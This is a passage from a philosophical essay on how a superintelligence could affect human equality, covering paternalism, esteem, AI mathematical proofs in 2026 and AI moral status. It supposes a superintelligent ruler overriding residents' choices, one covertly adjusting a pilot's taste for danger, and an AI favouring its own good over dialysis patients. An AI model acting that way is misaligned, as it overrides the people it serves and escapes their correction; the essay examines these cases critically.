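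A superintelligence's low estimate of human judgment is much less objectionable than Connor's belief, because it would be a true belief about how well people choose, whereas Connor's is a false belief about what people are worth. If Connor's belief does Derek no injustice as long as it stays idle, it is hard to see how the adviser's more modest belief could do the mayor one. But the open ruler acts on its belief. It forbids the pilot to climb *because* it thinks she chooses badly, so Bengtson and Munch's argument defends the adviser but not the ruler.

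### When the low estimate is correct

We could hardly ask a superintelligence to give up a true belief, because it would understand people less well without it, and pretending not to hold it would be dishonest. Volberg (2015), in *Implications of Paternalism and Buck-passing*, argues that if paternalism is wrong in itself and we have a duty to reduce wrongness, Quong's account makes impossible demands even on human beings. A being that noticed every mistake as it happened could not avoid negative judgments by minding its own business, as people sometimes can.

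Critics of Quong also point out that people don't have to be equally able or prudent to be moral equals, so noticing that a man is hopeless with money doesn't deny his moral status. Nor does it imply that he lacks the ability to manage his life, since everyone who has that ability sometimes uses it badly. The critics seem right. A superintelligence could consistently believe that every human chooses worse than it does and that each of them matters as much as anyone can.

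It is less clear that their standing would survive, because standing includes the weight given to people's views as well as to their interests. When the ruler forbids the pilot to climb, it may give her interests full weight, since it acts only for their sake. But her view of what makes her life worth living no longer settles what she does, even though the matter concerns only her. In this respect she counts for less than she did before the order, and this would be so even if the ruler thought her the wisest woman in the city. Because the ruler's belief is true, the order doesn't show contempt for her, but her view still has less weight than it did.

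Orders of this kind can also change what residents think of one another. If the ruler gave them only to people who chose badly, everyone would soon know who those people were. A general rule is kinder because it doesn't single anyone out. Human legislators usually couldn't single people out if they tried, because they know that some drivers will forget their seat belts but not which ones. The open ruler would know which ones, and residents would be aware of this.

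### Opacity respect

In *Respect and the Basis of Equality* (2011), the political philosopher Ian Carter describes a way of respecting people that doesn't depend on thinking them equally able. He argues that respecting people means treating them as "opaque" and paying attention only to their outward features as agents. As with Rawls's two moral powers, everyone who has the basic capacities of an agent to some minimum degree has the same status, and those who respect that status decline to measure how far above the minimum anyone is. For example, an official who registers voters may check that an applicant is an adult but may not ask how well she understands economics.

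Carter thinks this attitude belongs above all in the relation between political institutions and citizens. Critics have objected that his account would absurdly forbid much of the assessing that friends, teachers and employers have to do all the time. Carter (2019) replies in *Opacity Respect, Bureaucracy and Philanthropy* by distinguishing two versions of the account. One requires opacity respect only from the state. The other also requires individuals to show it towards one another's basic capacities as agents, while the state must extend it to certain further capacities. Both versions require more of the state than of individuals, which suggests that they would require more of the open ruler than of a superintelligence that was only somebody's tutor.

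A human official can treat people as opaque by leaving their files unopened. A superintelligence might learn as much from a minute's conversation, without trying to. But Carter (2021), in *Basic Equality Revisited*, explains that we can have reasons to attend only to the minimum without denying that people differ above it. So a superintelligence that knew about these differences could still decline to base its treatment of people on them. Judges try to do something similar when they disregard inadmissible evidence they have heard. People are not very good at this, and a machine might be better. Its designers could also test it by changing its beliefs about a resident's abilities, while keeping her above the minimum, and checking whether it still let her make the same decisions.

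That would not satisfy everyone. Carter describes opacity respect as abstaining from *looking* behind the exterior that people present, and a resident might mind being seen through even if nothing followed from it, just as she might mind a neighbour reading her diary. A superintelligence could also act on its knowledge without giving orders. Bennett, in *Intrusive Intervention and Opacity Respect*, uses Carter's idea to argue that forcing interventions on offenders' brains is disrespectful. A superintelligence that quietly adjusted the pilot's taste for danger would never have to forbid her anything, but it would treat her as even less opaque than if it had given her an order.

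Someone also has to set the minimum level of ability that opacity respect requires. If the superintelligence set it by the standard of its own abilities, every human would fall below it, and opacity respect would protect nobody. So it would have to be a human minimum, such as the one doctors use when they ask whether a patient understands a procedure, its risks and its benefits. The superintelligence would have to accept that test even though it could see how crude it is.

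Quong's and Carter's views have conflicting implications for a superintelligence. Quong thinks paternalism is easier to justify in a friend than in a state, because the friend acts on detailed knowledge of your situation while the state treats everyone alike. Carter thinks political institutions should avoid assessing people in detail. The open ruler would have the friend's knowledge and more than the state's power. It might reconcile the two views by using what it knows about a resident to decide how to explain something to her, but not to decide whether a choice is hers to make.

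### Four kinds of order

Not every order depends on a low opinion of the people who receive it. One test is whether the order would still make sense if everyone under it were as capable as the ruler.

Even a city of superintelligences would need traffic rules, so orders that coordinate people imply nothing about anyone's competence.

Orders that protect other people also pass the test, since even very clever people can harm their neighbours. When the ruler forbids an infected traveller to board a train, it doesn't suggest that she can't run her own life. It may suggest that she can't be trusted to stay at home voluntarily, but that is a doubt about her goodwill, and an order that binds everybody doesn't single her out. Some orders only appear to belong in this group. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of stopping companies from making cigarettes in order to protect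 smokers who know and accept the risks, which implies a low opinion of the smokers even though the order is addressed to the manufacturers.

Other orders make up for missing facts. In John Stuart Mill's example, a man is about to step onto a damaged bridge and there is no time to warn him. Stopping him implies only that he hasn't heard about the damage, which could happen to anyone. Those who accept only this "soft" paternalism would let him go ahead once he knew, even if he meant to kill himself. A superintelligence would rarely need such orders, because it could usually warn people in time. But it would always know something they didn't, and if it could say "you would agree if you knew what I know" about every choice, missing facts would become an excuse for ruling people completely. To prevent this, such an order should lapse once the ruler has explained the facts, whatever the person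 then decides. If the ruler says that the person can't follow the explanation, it is also judging her abilities, and it should have to show that she falls below the human minimum.

The orders that imply a low opinion of a person are those that override the person's own aims. If a motorcyclist knows the risks and values the wind in his hair more than his safety, a helmet law can be for his good only if he is mistaken about what is good for him. The same is true of the pilot and her mountains. A driver who wants to be safe but keeps forgetting her seat belt is a milder case, since the law serves her own aim and implies only that her memory is unreliable. She might even ask for such a rule. In one savings plan the encyclopedia describes, employees commit in advance to putting part of their future pay rises into a pension. If the ruler bound only people who had asked to be bound, it would be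 acting on their opinion of themselves.

There may be exceptions even among orders that override people's aims. Davies (2017), in *Paternalism and evaluative shift*, offers a justification of paternalism towards people whose values will change significantly, and it doesn't rely on doubting anyone's competence. The ruler might foresee that the pilot will have a daughter in six years and will then be horrified by the risks she takes now. It could forbid her to climb for the sake of the person she will become, without thinking that she reasons badly today. This answers Quong better than it answers Shiffrin, because it is still the pilot's place to decide how much her future self should count.

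The same order can be of more than one kind. The nine-day quarantine coordinates the residents and protects each of them from the rest, and these reasons justify it whatever the ruler thinks of their competence. But if the ruler also applied it to a hermit on the edge of the city who met nobody, knew about the virus and wanted to go for a walk, the order could in his case only be overriding his aims. Residents would have to know the ruler's reasons to tell which kind of order they were under, so a ruler that wanted to avoid insulting them would have to publish its reasons and limit its orders to what those reasons supported.

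### A patient's choice of treatment

Suppose a singer has an illness that will become chronic unless treatment cures it. She would choose a treatment that works 90% of the time and won't harm her voice. The superintelligence recommends another that works 99% of the time but will permanently roughen her voice.

It would be odd to call her choice incompetent, since it succeeds nine times in ten, and it may not even be a mistake. Her treatment has a 90 percent chance of curing her and the other has a 99 percent chance, so she is right to refuse the other if she would accept nine more chances in 100 of a chronic illness to keep her voice. The superintelligence may know both success rates perfectly, but they don't measure how much keeping her voice is worth to her.

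The superintelligence could advise her, make the better treatment a default she can refuse, or order her to have it. The choice makes a large difference when many people are in her position. Suppose that 1,000 patients face the same two treatments and would all choose the 90 per cent one if left alone. As invented figures, suppose that 600 of them would switch if advised to, and 900 would accept the better treatment as a default.

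| Arrangement | Patients who get the 99 per cent treatment | Expected chronic illnesses | Patients treated against their will |
|---|---|---|---|
| No involvement | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Advice | 600 | 46 | 0 |
| Default | 900 | 19 | 0 |
| Order | 1,000 | 10 | 100 |

Advice prevents more than half of the chronic illnesses, and giving it assumes only that patients didn't know the success rates. Giving them the figures even expresses some confidence that they can use them. On Hojlund's view, the superintelligence might still fail to regard the singer as an equal if it expected her to decide wrongly. But it has no reason to expect this until it knows how much she values her voice.

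The default prevents another 27 chronic illnesses. It relies on people's tendency to accept whatever someone has arranged for them, which is why automatic enrolment in pension schemes increases saving. This assumption is mildly unflattering, but it applies to people in general, and anyone can escape it by saying no. But the patients have to know about the default. Groll points out that a doctor who operates on a patient before the patient has heard that he needs surgery is still being paternalistic, even though the patient has made no decision for the doctor to override. If the singer learned only after waking up that she had been free to refuse, the default would have been little better than an order.

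The order prevents only nine more chronic illnesses than the default, by forcing treatment on 100 people who have refused it. About 90 of them would have recovered with the treatment they preferred, so they lose their voices without any benefit to their health. All 100 have seen the figures, so the order can't be correcting a lack of information. Whoever gives it must assume either that they are wrong about what their voices are worth to them or that being right doesn't entitle them to decide. Quong objects to the first assumption as a low opinion of them, and Shiffrin objects to the second as an intrusion. If the gap between the treatments were larger, or the illness were fatal, an order would save many more people and the case for accepting this harm would be stronger, but the order would still rest on the same assumptions about them.

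Even a superintelligence that let the singer refuse might not be treating her as an equal. Groll compares two patients who need a feeding tube and don't want one. Bob understands his situation, so his doctor must accept his refusal rather than weigh it against the benefits of the tube. Carl is too confused to decide for himself. The person who decides for him may still respect his wishes, but only because forcing the tube on him would do him more harm than good. Neither patient is given the tube, because neither wants it. But Carl's wishes count only as part of his welfare, whereas Bob has the authority to refuse.

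A benevolent superintelligence could easily treat everyone like Carl. It might let the singer refuse because it had calculated that the distress of a forced treatment would outweigh nine extra chances of a cure. She would notice nothing wrong unless the numbers changed. If her own treatment worked only 40 times in 100, the same calculation might favor forcing the other treatment on her, and the superintelligence would overrule her. By contrast, Bob's doctor has to accept Bob's refusal even though Bob can't get enough nutrition to survive without the tube.

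## Whether greater ability lowers human esteem without any command

A superintelligent adviser could give no orders, leave the singer to choose her treatment and the mayor to govern, and still be better than both at everything they do. When it publishes a plan for the next outbreak, anyone can see that no epidemiologist in the city could have written it. If it also writes better songs than the singer, residents may come to admire it more than they admire one another, and perhaps to think less of themselves. Whether this would amount to a hierarchy depends on what the admiration leads to.

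### Admiration and its consequences

In *Equality and Hierarchy*, Wolff asks which hierarchies a society of equals could accept. One candidate is what Carina Fourie calls a hierarchy of esteem, which ranks people by qualities such as intelligence, moral character or beauty. Fourie thinks these qualities should be met with praise and nothing more, least of all material reward. Wolff doubts that we would want to abolish such admiration even if we could. On this account the adviser's brilliance is harmless, since a resident loses nothing by admiring its plan.

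Wolff takes an example from the political philosopher David Miller. John is a better doctor than Peter, so Miller prefers to see John when ill, but he otherwise treats the two men as equals. Wolff worries about what he calls "overspill", where people who know that John is an excellent doctor may also start listening more carefully to his political opinions, or offer him a better seat at a community event.

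Miller's limit would hardly restrain deference to a superintelligence, because the superintelligence would know more than people do about almost everything. Residents who followed its advice about medicine, then schools, then their marriages would be right each time to think it knew more than they did. The limit would still apply to matters that expertise doesn't settle, such as whose interests count. A resident can sensibly ask the superintelligence how a new power station would affect the city. But she would exceed the limit if her admiration led her to think that its wish for more electricity matters more than her neighbour's wish for a quiet street.

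Some familiar signs of rank would point the other way. Wolff quotes the philosopher Marilyn Frye, who argues that differences in power always show up as differences in access. Students fit in with their professors' office hours, for example, and a president can reach almost anybody but is hard for almost everyone else to reach. The adviser answers anyone, including a father worried about a rash at four in the morning, so in this respect it is more like a servant than a lord. But it might know far more about the residents than they could find out about it.

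Wolff also reports Adam Smith's remark that no society has ever based its rules of precedence on personal qualities. Age, wealth and birth have mattered more. This suggests that greater ability seldom creates rank by itself, although the people Smith had in mind differed far less in ability from one another than they would from a superintelligence.

### How a wish for esteem becomes a claim to rank

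In a hierarchy of esteem, as Anderson understands it, the higher group monopolises honour and despises everybody else. Her reading of Rousseau's *Discourse on the Origin of Inequality* explains how ordinary admiration in a society might develop into such a hierarchy.

Rousseau imagines people who at first forage alone and don't care what anyone thinks of them. Some are cleverer than others, but nobody honours them for it. Later they hunt and take pride in outdoing their prey, but they still don't compare themselves with one another to see who is more admirable. Later still they live in villages, where they sing and dance together, and each wants the others to watch. Rousseau calls this desire for recognition *amour-propre*. It brings vanity and envy, but the villagers remain equals because they all insist on civil treatment and each family can supply its own needs.

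Hierarchy begins with farming, metalworking and trade. A few people acquire all the land, and everyone else has to work for them. The landowners can then make others flatter them, and in time the poor come to admire wealth sincerely. The interests of the rich then count for more, and finally the rich command the poor. Anderson finds the same sequence in one sentence of Rousseau's, where the wish to be valued leads to a wish for consideration and then to a claim on other people.

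In this story, some people want more admiration than others get, and they control something that everyone needs. The adviser knows so much that it might control such a thing without wanting the admiration. If it didn't care about honour, it would have no reason to turn honour into privileges, but the people around it might care a great deal. Anderson describes how a priesthood can arise by accident, when most of the men who know a society's rituals die before passing them on and the survivors keep the knowledge to themselves. A company that owned the adviser, or a few officials who alone could question it, would be in a similar position.

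Generosity can also lower the standing of the people who receive it. Anderson compares two neighbouring peoples of New Guinea, the Enga and the Melpa. In the Enga's ritual exchange, everyone had to give exactly one pig and receive exactly one, so nobody could give more than another could return. Among the Melpa, who had no such rule, "Big Men" competed to give more than their rivals could repay, and people too poor to give anything back became "rubbish men", whom a Big Man could command as servants. Nobody could repay the adviser for a cure, so if the city honoured givers and despised those who gave nothing in return, every resident would be in the position of a rubbish man.

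The city could avoid this by not expecting a return, as it expects none from people who borrow from a public library. The adviser could also share the credit. In some hunter-gatherer bands, each hunter has to use a weapon that someone else made, so that the maker can take some credit for the kill. A superintelligence that had learned medicine from what human doctors wrote could truthfully give them some of the credit for its cures.

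Anderson argues that whether competition for esteem produces a hierarchy depends on norms about what is admirable and norms about who gets a chance to win admiration. She draws on the practices of various tribal societies to assemble rules that would keep such competition harmless. The rules provide many paths to renown, let anyone train and compete, allow several people to earn the same honour, and forbid anyone to convert honour into authority. Under these rules, even the most talented person loses some contests.

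A superintelligence might never lose a contest, and no human child could catch up with it through training, so its advantage would resemble a hereditary caste's more than a gifted person's. The superintelligent adviser does still follow the rule against converting honour into authority, and the city could still allow several people to earn the same honour.

### Ten people and ten skills

Michael Walzer and Miller have both defended the ideal of complex equality. Walzer, as Wolff recounts, divides social life into spheres with their own principles of distribution, and objects when success in one sphere brings rewards in another. For example, a promising scholar should get an education, but should not get rich for promise alone. If different people come out ahead in different spheres, nobody ranks above anyone else overall, so people can be equals without being equally good at anything.

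A small example shows how a superintelligence would affect this balance. Ten villagers practise ten skills, from baking to diagnosing illness, and judges score them out of ten. Each villager scores 9 at a different skill and 5 at the other nine, for a total of 54. Any two villagers each beat the other at one skill and tie at the remaining eight. A superintelligence then arrives and scores 10 at everything. The villagers' loss depends on how they award honours.

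| Who receives an honour | Each villager before | Each villager after | The newcomer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The best performer at each skill | 1 | 0 | 10 |
| Anyone who scores 8 or more | 1 | 1 | 10 |
| The best human at each skill | 1 | 1 | Not eligible |

The villagers are still one another's equals under all three rules, but under the first they are equal because none of them has any honours left. Loidl (2025), in *On the Nature, Value, and Justification of Egalitarian Social Relations*, argues that people need a decent level of esteem from others to pursue their larger goals in a society. A villager with no honours might fall below that level. But a decent level is much less than first place, and the second rule could provide it even if the newcomer won everything.

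No rule restores complex equality between the villagers and the newcomer. When the baker and the doctor disagree about who is more accomplished, each can point to something they do better than the other. Neither does anything better than the newcomer, so they can only decline to make the comparison, as they do under the third rule.

Comparison with the newcomer would do the villagers more damage if the newcomer were much further ahead. Suppose the judges have to extend their scale to 1,000 to measure its ability. The baker's 9 and her neighbour's 5 now look almost the same, and the villagers may stop noticing the differences they used to admire in one another.

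Some comparisons are also hard to avoid. Villagers can enjoy a neighbour's fiddle playing without asking who plays better, but a sick villager wants the best diagnosis available. She and everyone else go to the newcomer, so the doctor has no patients left, even though nobody thinks less of him. A prize for the best human diagnosis would not restore what he has lost, because people admired him for making them well. Anderson makes a related point about sport, which she regards as a special case because spectators enjoy athletes' courage and discipline for their own sake. Elsewhere these virtues are supposed to achieve something, and treating them as a game replaces that purpose with winning.

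The balance among the villagers can also fail if one of them controls access to the newcomer. If only the baker can talk to it, and she enters its work as her own, she wins all ten honours under the first rule. If everyone has access and does the same, they all score 10 at everything, and nobody can tell from the scores which villager is good at what.

### Minor characters in their own story

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Amputation of Destiny* discusses the Culture, a civilisation in Iain M. Banks's novels whose people live for about four hundred years in health and luxury while superintelligent Minds run their ships and cities. Banks writes that the one desire the Culture cannot satisfy from within is "the urge not to feel useless", and its people try to satisfy it by doing good works among less advanced civilisations. Yudkowsky replies that the Minds could do those works better and faster.

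Yudkowsky compares the Culture with Narnia, where four children help the lion Aslan defeat the White Witch. Aslan musters the army before the children arrive and doesn't obviously need them, so the children are "just along for the ride". Yudkowsky asks readers whether they would prefer the Culture's wealth, health and freedom without Minds taking over as main characters. He thinks the answer is important evidence about what kind of future to build.

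Yudkowsky objects to having to share a playing field with greater minds, but not to their mere existence. He thinks the universe is so large that it already contains vast numbers of them, and that they do us no harm. He would keep superintelligences off the playing field, or else create human-level minds whose emotions let them live beside a superintelligence without feeling overshadowed. He would also make the first superintelligence without subjective experience if possible, and let existing people grow more intelligent at a pace that was good for them.

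This worry is about what people accomplish, which can differ from how much others admire them. The Narnian children are heroes to everyone they meet. The mayor could be admired in the same way if she received credit for a plan that the adviser wrote and any other mayor would have adopted. Removing the adviser's feelings wouldn't help her much, since a machine without experiences could make her just as unnecessary.

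One reader of the essay objected that he would not be the main character in any case, so he had no reason to care. This is a good reply for individuals, because almost everyone already lives among people who are better than they are at whatever they do best, and gets esteem mostly from family, friends and colleagues. It is less convincing for humanity as a whole, which has not had a superior before. Another reader pointed out that we don't think of calling a plumber to fix a broken tap as a failure of self-reliance, but most people who call a plumber still do something else for themselves.

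A third reader argued that if people could grow into Minds, whoever grew fastest would overshadow the rest. Yudkowsky suggested that a single governing system could separate people who grew too fast from the others, or slow down their experience of time. Another reader predicted that the less competent would still know they were overshadowed and would resent it. This reader preferred to create many new people who cared little about status and would sincerely admire the existing ones. But the new people would have been made to provide admiration, and those they admired might not value it much once they knew that.

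A critic whom Yudkowsky addresses as Robin complained that the essay only reported Yudkowsky's preferences, which many readers plainly didn't share. Yudkowsky asked what other kind of argument anyone could give about what makes a life worth living. He may be right that there is no other kind, but then his worry applies only to people who feel as he does, and several people who replied said they would be happy to live in the Culture.

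One reader recalled a reply in Banks's novel *Look to Windward*, in which a famous composer asks a Mind whether it could write symphonies as beautiful as his. The Mind says that it could, but that this takes nothing away from his achievement, and compares him to someone who climbs a mountain when a helicopter could have taken him to the top. The comparison works well for composing and climbing but less well for medicine, because a patient would want treatment from whoever could do it best.

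Greater machine ability may threaten even leisure pursuits such as climbing. According to the summary in *David Udell's Shortform*, Nick Bostrom's book *Deep Utopia* describes machines that eventually outdo people at leisure as well as work. Someone who wanted to understand a subject could ask a machine to put the knowledge in her head, so studying books and solving problems in order to learn would be pointless suffering.

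### Chess and Go

Chess players have lived with superior machines for longer than almost anyone else. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, and a free phone app can now beat any human. Yet when eighteen-year-old Gukesh Dommaraju became world champion in December 2024, in a match with a $2.5 million prize fund, crowds met him at the airport in Chennai. His home state gave him 50 million rupees, and India awarded him its highest sporting honour.

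Chess follows the third rule in the table. Human tournaments don't admit machines, and organisers punish players who secretly consult one. People accept this easily because nobody needs the winning move for anything else. The honours Gukesh received show that people can greatly admire a human performance while knowing that a machine would do better. But chess players might have enjoyed even more prestige without machines. Online play during the pandemic and a popular television series also brought many people to the game for reasons unrelated to how well machines play.

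Chess players have lost esteem as judges of the game. Broadcasts often show a computer's evaluation beside the board, so a beginner can see that the champion has blundered before the champion realizes it. People can also use their phones to find the best move, when they once had to ask a grandmaster.

In Go the loss was more personal. Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in history, lost four of five games to Google DeepMind's AlphaGo in 2016. When he retired in 2019, he said that even if he became the world's best player, there would be an entity that nobody could defeat. He told *The New York Times* in 2024 that people used to be in awe of originality in Go, but that much of this awe had disappeared since AI arrived. Lee was still famous and admired, but he had begun to compare himself with the machine, and admiration from people who did not make that comparison could not restore his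 pleasure in the game.

### Mathematics after the Riemann hypothesis

Mathematics is a harder case than chess because people want its results as well as its performances. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released AI-written papers that included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to many optimisation problems. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz had worked towards a proof for many years. Her husband, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, reports in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that their nine-year-old son taunted her, saying she had "got cooked" because a robot had solved the problem of her whole career.

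The boy was treating the machine as a competitor who had won, while Moshkovitz responded more like a peer reviewer. She told Aaronson that the paper was so badly written that nobody could read it without help from an AI, that it relied on a bizarre new construction, and that a more natural proof might still exist. She could also imagine mathematics becoming "heavenly" for people with creative ideas, with AI helping them check and carry out those ideas.

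Six weeks later, on 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed that had been open since 1859. He found it with Claude, the company's AI. The proof consisted of 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, thinks this is probably more Lean code than people have ever written. Independent mathematicians confirmed the proof the next day.

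Mathematicians described a loss, though few of them described it as a loss of other people's respect. Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, expects people to remember the proof as the moment they realised that AI had overtaken humans in perhaps the hardest of mental activities. He compares it to waking to find that a mountain outside the bedroom window has vanished and that the other landmarks may soon follow. After Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof of another famous conjecture on a single day, Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, wrote that he had been doing so even though he doesn't much like alcohol. These are the reactions of a few people who wrote publicly within days of the news, so they give little evidence of whether students, universities or the public now admire mathematicians less.

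It is also unclear who should get the credit. Alpöge wrote that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line", and *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) devotes a section to how much Alpöge's part mattered. The Clay Mathematics Institute has offered a million dollars for a solution since 2000. According to *What does AI's proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?* (Forshaw, 2026), the institute's president, Martin Bridson, said that the rules came from a "pre-AI era" and that the institute had not decided whether to pay. Nobody had needed to say whether the prize was for the best performer or the best human, because the best performer had always been human.

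Some mathematicians want to change what their profession admires, which is the first of Anderson's two kinds of norm. In *After the heroes*, McBurnett (2026) quotes a lecture that Terence Tao, a mathematician at UCLA, gave some months before the Riemann proof. Tao argued that mathematicians should care less about being first to solve a problem and more about "proof digestion", which includes explaining, refereeing and improving proofs. He especially values replacing a theorem's first proof with the right one. The Riemann proof left plenty of this work to do. Soon after it was announced, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard said that "we don't even know why the theorem is true" (quoted in McBurnett, 2026).

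The 2027 rules of the Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading conference in theoretical computer science, change who gets a chance to win admiration. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* explains that AI tools had made it much easier to write papers that solve important problems without understanding them. The organisers feared a flood of submissions, and talks by speakers who couldn't answer basic questions. Each author may therefore submit at most five papers, under their own name, and each paper needs a video in which an author explains it. STOC received 1,665 submissions, compared with the 1,200 to 1,600 the committee expected and about 800 in each of the two previous years.

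STOC's *Call for Papers* requires all listed authors to be human but lets them use AI if they disclose any substantial use. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* call for a 20- to 30-minute video in which an author appears on screen and presents the work in person. Reviewers need not watch the video, but they may reject a paper for a poor talk alone. In the village, this would be like letting every baker use the newcomer's recipe and then asking each of them why the bread rises.

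The committee wanted a manageable conference with useful talks, and it still treats the paper as the main thing to evaluate. Even so, its rules reward a person's own understanding, which a superior machine doesn't make redundant. A machine can prove a theorem for an engineer who needs it, or diagnose a patient, but it can't do the understanding for a mathematician who wants to know why the theorem is true. Machines may soon explain proofs better than any human, but her understanding would still be an achievement, and colleagues could admire her for it without pretending that she was the first or the best.

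This kind of esteem is probably safer within the profession than outside it. Colleagues know how hard a proof is to understand, but a government that paid mathematicians mainly for new theorems might see little reason to pay them for understanding a machine's theorems. The esteem also depends on whether understanding still takes effort. In the world Udell describes, where a machine can put knowledge directly into someone's head, a good video would show only that its author had asked for the knowledge.

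## Whether a superintelligence would have higher moral standing

Mathematicians can admire a machine's proofs without thinking that the machine matters more than they do. But people usually explain why a human being matters more than a dog by pointing to human abilities, and a superintelligence would have many of those abilities to a far greater degree. Suppose a storm leaves a city with only enough electricity for either the dialysis ward or the superintelligence's computers, and losing power would seriously harm the superintelligence. If greater abilities give a being a stronger claim not to be harmed, the patients may have the weaker claim.

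Moral status concerns what others owe the superintelligence for its own sake, while the patients' standing concerns how much their interests count when it decides where the electricity goes. A superintelligence with the same status as a resident might favour itself, as people often do, and one with higher status might switch itself off to keep the ward running. Benevolence doesn't settle how it would choose either, because it could reliably aim at human good and still give more weight to its own good, or to that of other AI systems, when these conflict with human good.

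A superintelligence may also have no good of its own. In *The Full Rights Dilemma for A.I. Systems of Debatable Personhood*, Schwitzgebel (2023) assumes that an AI without conscious experience would fall far short of being a person, though philosophers who follow Rawls can disagree. He expects people to build AI systems without being able to tell whether they are conscious. In his example, a fire threatens six robots in one room and five humans in another, and rescuers can save only one group. If each robot has a 15 per cent chance of being a person, the rescuers might count it as 0.15 of a person. Six robots would then count for 0.9 of a person, so the rescuers would save the humans, but a hundred robots would count for 15 and would be saved instead.

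Schwitzgebel finds this compromise unsatisfactory because it would treat any robots that really were persons as second-class citizens. It also gives strange results if some beings could have a higher moral status than humans. If there is a 1 per cent chance that the superintelligence matters as much as 1,000 people, the compromise counts it as ten people, so it should get the electricity ahead of a ward with nine patients. Even someone who thinks higher status very unlikely therefore has a reason to ask whether it is possible.

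### Thresholds and degrees

The philosopher Allen Buchanan doubts that enhancement could give a being higher moral status than a person has. Agar (2012) describes his view in *Why is it possible to enhance moral status* and argues against it. For Buchanan, a person is a being that can reason about what to do, answer to others for its conduct and ask them to answer for theirs. As with Rawls's two moral powers, every being with this capacity has the same status, however well it reasons. If engineers greatly improved someone's reasoning, Buchanan thinks the result would be "an enhanced person, not a new kind of being". He allows that superior beings might be more morally admirable than we are. On this view, a superintelligence could deserve more esteem than any human and still have the same moral status.

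Agar replies with Thomas Douglas's distinction between two kinds of threshold. Beyond a strong threshold, no improvement affects status, while beyond a weak one, moderate improvements don't but very large ones might. A language school uses weak thresholds when it treats all its intermediate students as intermediate, from those who barely got in to those who nearly made the advanced class. All human persons might similarly belong to one class with another above it. Equality among humans is the main reason to believe in a threshold, but it is consistent with both kinds, so we can't infer from it where a superintelligence would belong.

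Buchanan's better argument is that nobody has managed to say what a being would need to enter the higher class. Agar answers that we should expect this, because if the entry requirement is a cognitive ability, anyone who really understood it would have it, just as anyone who really understands Gödel's incompleteness theorem can reproduce the main steps of the proof. This seems too strong, since a beginner at chess can understand what playing blindfold involves without being able to do it. But Agar could say that the beginner doesn't need to see why the ability *matters*, which is what Agar thinks we would miss.

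Agar suggests that we defer to sincere beings with greater cognitive powers, as he defers to mathematicians who tell him that 0.999 recurring equals 1, although it still seems absurd to him. But anyone can learn a proof of that equation, and a computer checked every line of the Riemann proof. Nobody could check a superintelligence's claim that it mattered more than people do, and the claim would serve its own interest. It might equally report that it had found no status above personhood, and Agar would then have to defer to that. His argument is a good reason to keep the question open, but it only weakly supports the view that a superintelligence would have higher moral standing.

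Other philosophers think moral status has no top class because it comes in degrees. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) describes Shelly Kagan's view that each interest should be weighted by the status of the being that has it, and that this status depends on psychological abilities and potential. On his view, if two beings had equally bad headaches, the headache of the being with higher status would matter more.

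Jeff McMahan applies a similar idea to killing. In Agar's account, McMahan points out that most people would allow the sacrifice of a few power-station workers if nothing else could stop a reactor from destroying a town. So although people often call persons inviolable, killing them is very hard, but not impossible, to justify. There could therefore be beings with stronger protection, whom it would be wrong to kill even to save enough humans to justify killing one human.

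If moral status rises with ability, cleverer people should matter more than others, which hardly anybody accepts. Thresholds avoid this implication but can look arbitrary. *Arbitrariness and the threshold for moral status* explains that it is hard to see why a being that just reaches the required level of some ability should have a status that a being just below it lacks. Agar's weak thresholds would face this objection at both the bottom and the top of personhood.

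People also apply their views about ability inconsistently. McMahan (2009), in *Cognitive Disability and Cognitive Enhancement*, observes that most people would allow surgeons to kill a chimpanzee if its organs could save a human adult. Nobody suggests killing a human with mental capacities no higher than the chimpanzee's, even to save several others. McMahan thinks nobody has shown how to reconcile these beliefs. If humans outrank chimpanzees because of their abilities, a superintelligence might outrank humans for the same reason. If people are protected because they belong to the human species, greater ability wouldn't raise a superintelligence above them. An ability could place humans above chimpanzees and level with a superintelligence only if everyone who met some minimum had it equally. Buchanan's accountability is a plausible candidate, but it doesn't explain why humans who lack it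 are protected.

### Three routes to superhuman status

In *Superhuman Moral Standing*, Schwitzgebel describes three ways in which a being might come to matter more than a human. (He writes "standing" where Buchanan and Kagan write "status".)

One way a superintelligence could have higher moral standing is by having much more of something that already matters, such as pleasure, rationality or the ability to flourish in friendship, work and play. The threshold view is strongest here. As Schwitzgebel notes, we don't give extra consideration to people who feel joy and misery more intensely or are more rational. If reaching a certain level is enough for equal standing, a superintelligence far above that level would still be our equal. To have higher standing, it would need so much more that the difference became one of kind, which is Agar's weak threshold again. Or it could have equal status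 in principle and still get more weight in practice, as utilitarians usually put humans before mice because humans can have richer experiences.

A superintelligence is by definition more capable than people, but it need not be happier or sadder. Schwitzgebel points out in his 2023 paper that humans appear to exceed every other known animal in pleasure and suffering, in reasoning and in what they can achieve together, so nobody has had to decide which of these matters most for moral standing. An AI that reasoned far better than anyone but felt nothing would rank above us on some theories, level with us on others, and below us on theories that require feeling.

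A being might also have higher moral status because of a property that humans lack. Sea turtles can feel pain, but they can't understand cryptocurrency or follow ethical norms, and we may be similarly unable to conceive of such a property. A threshold for rationality can't rule this out, because the new property wouldn't be more rationality. Philosophers who think that only one thing grounds moral status can deny that anything else counts, but those who accept several grounds have no obvious reason to think that humans possess all of them. Of the arguments for higher status, this one does best against the threshold view, but it relies on a property that nobody can describe. Our inability to rule out such a property is also no evidence that a superintelligence would have it.

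Schwitzgebel's remaining route depends on how we count persons and requires no superior quality. Like the artificial persons that Howells-Whitaker and Lazar describe, his "fission-fusion monster" can split into copies and merge again. Suppose it splits into a thousand copies, and 200 of them leave to live separately. If every copy has a vote, the monster can win an election by splitting the day before. If all the copies share one vote, those that want to live separately have almost no say unless they merge again, which for them might be like dying.

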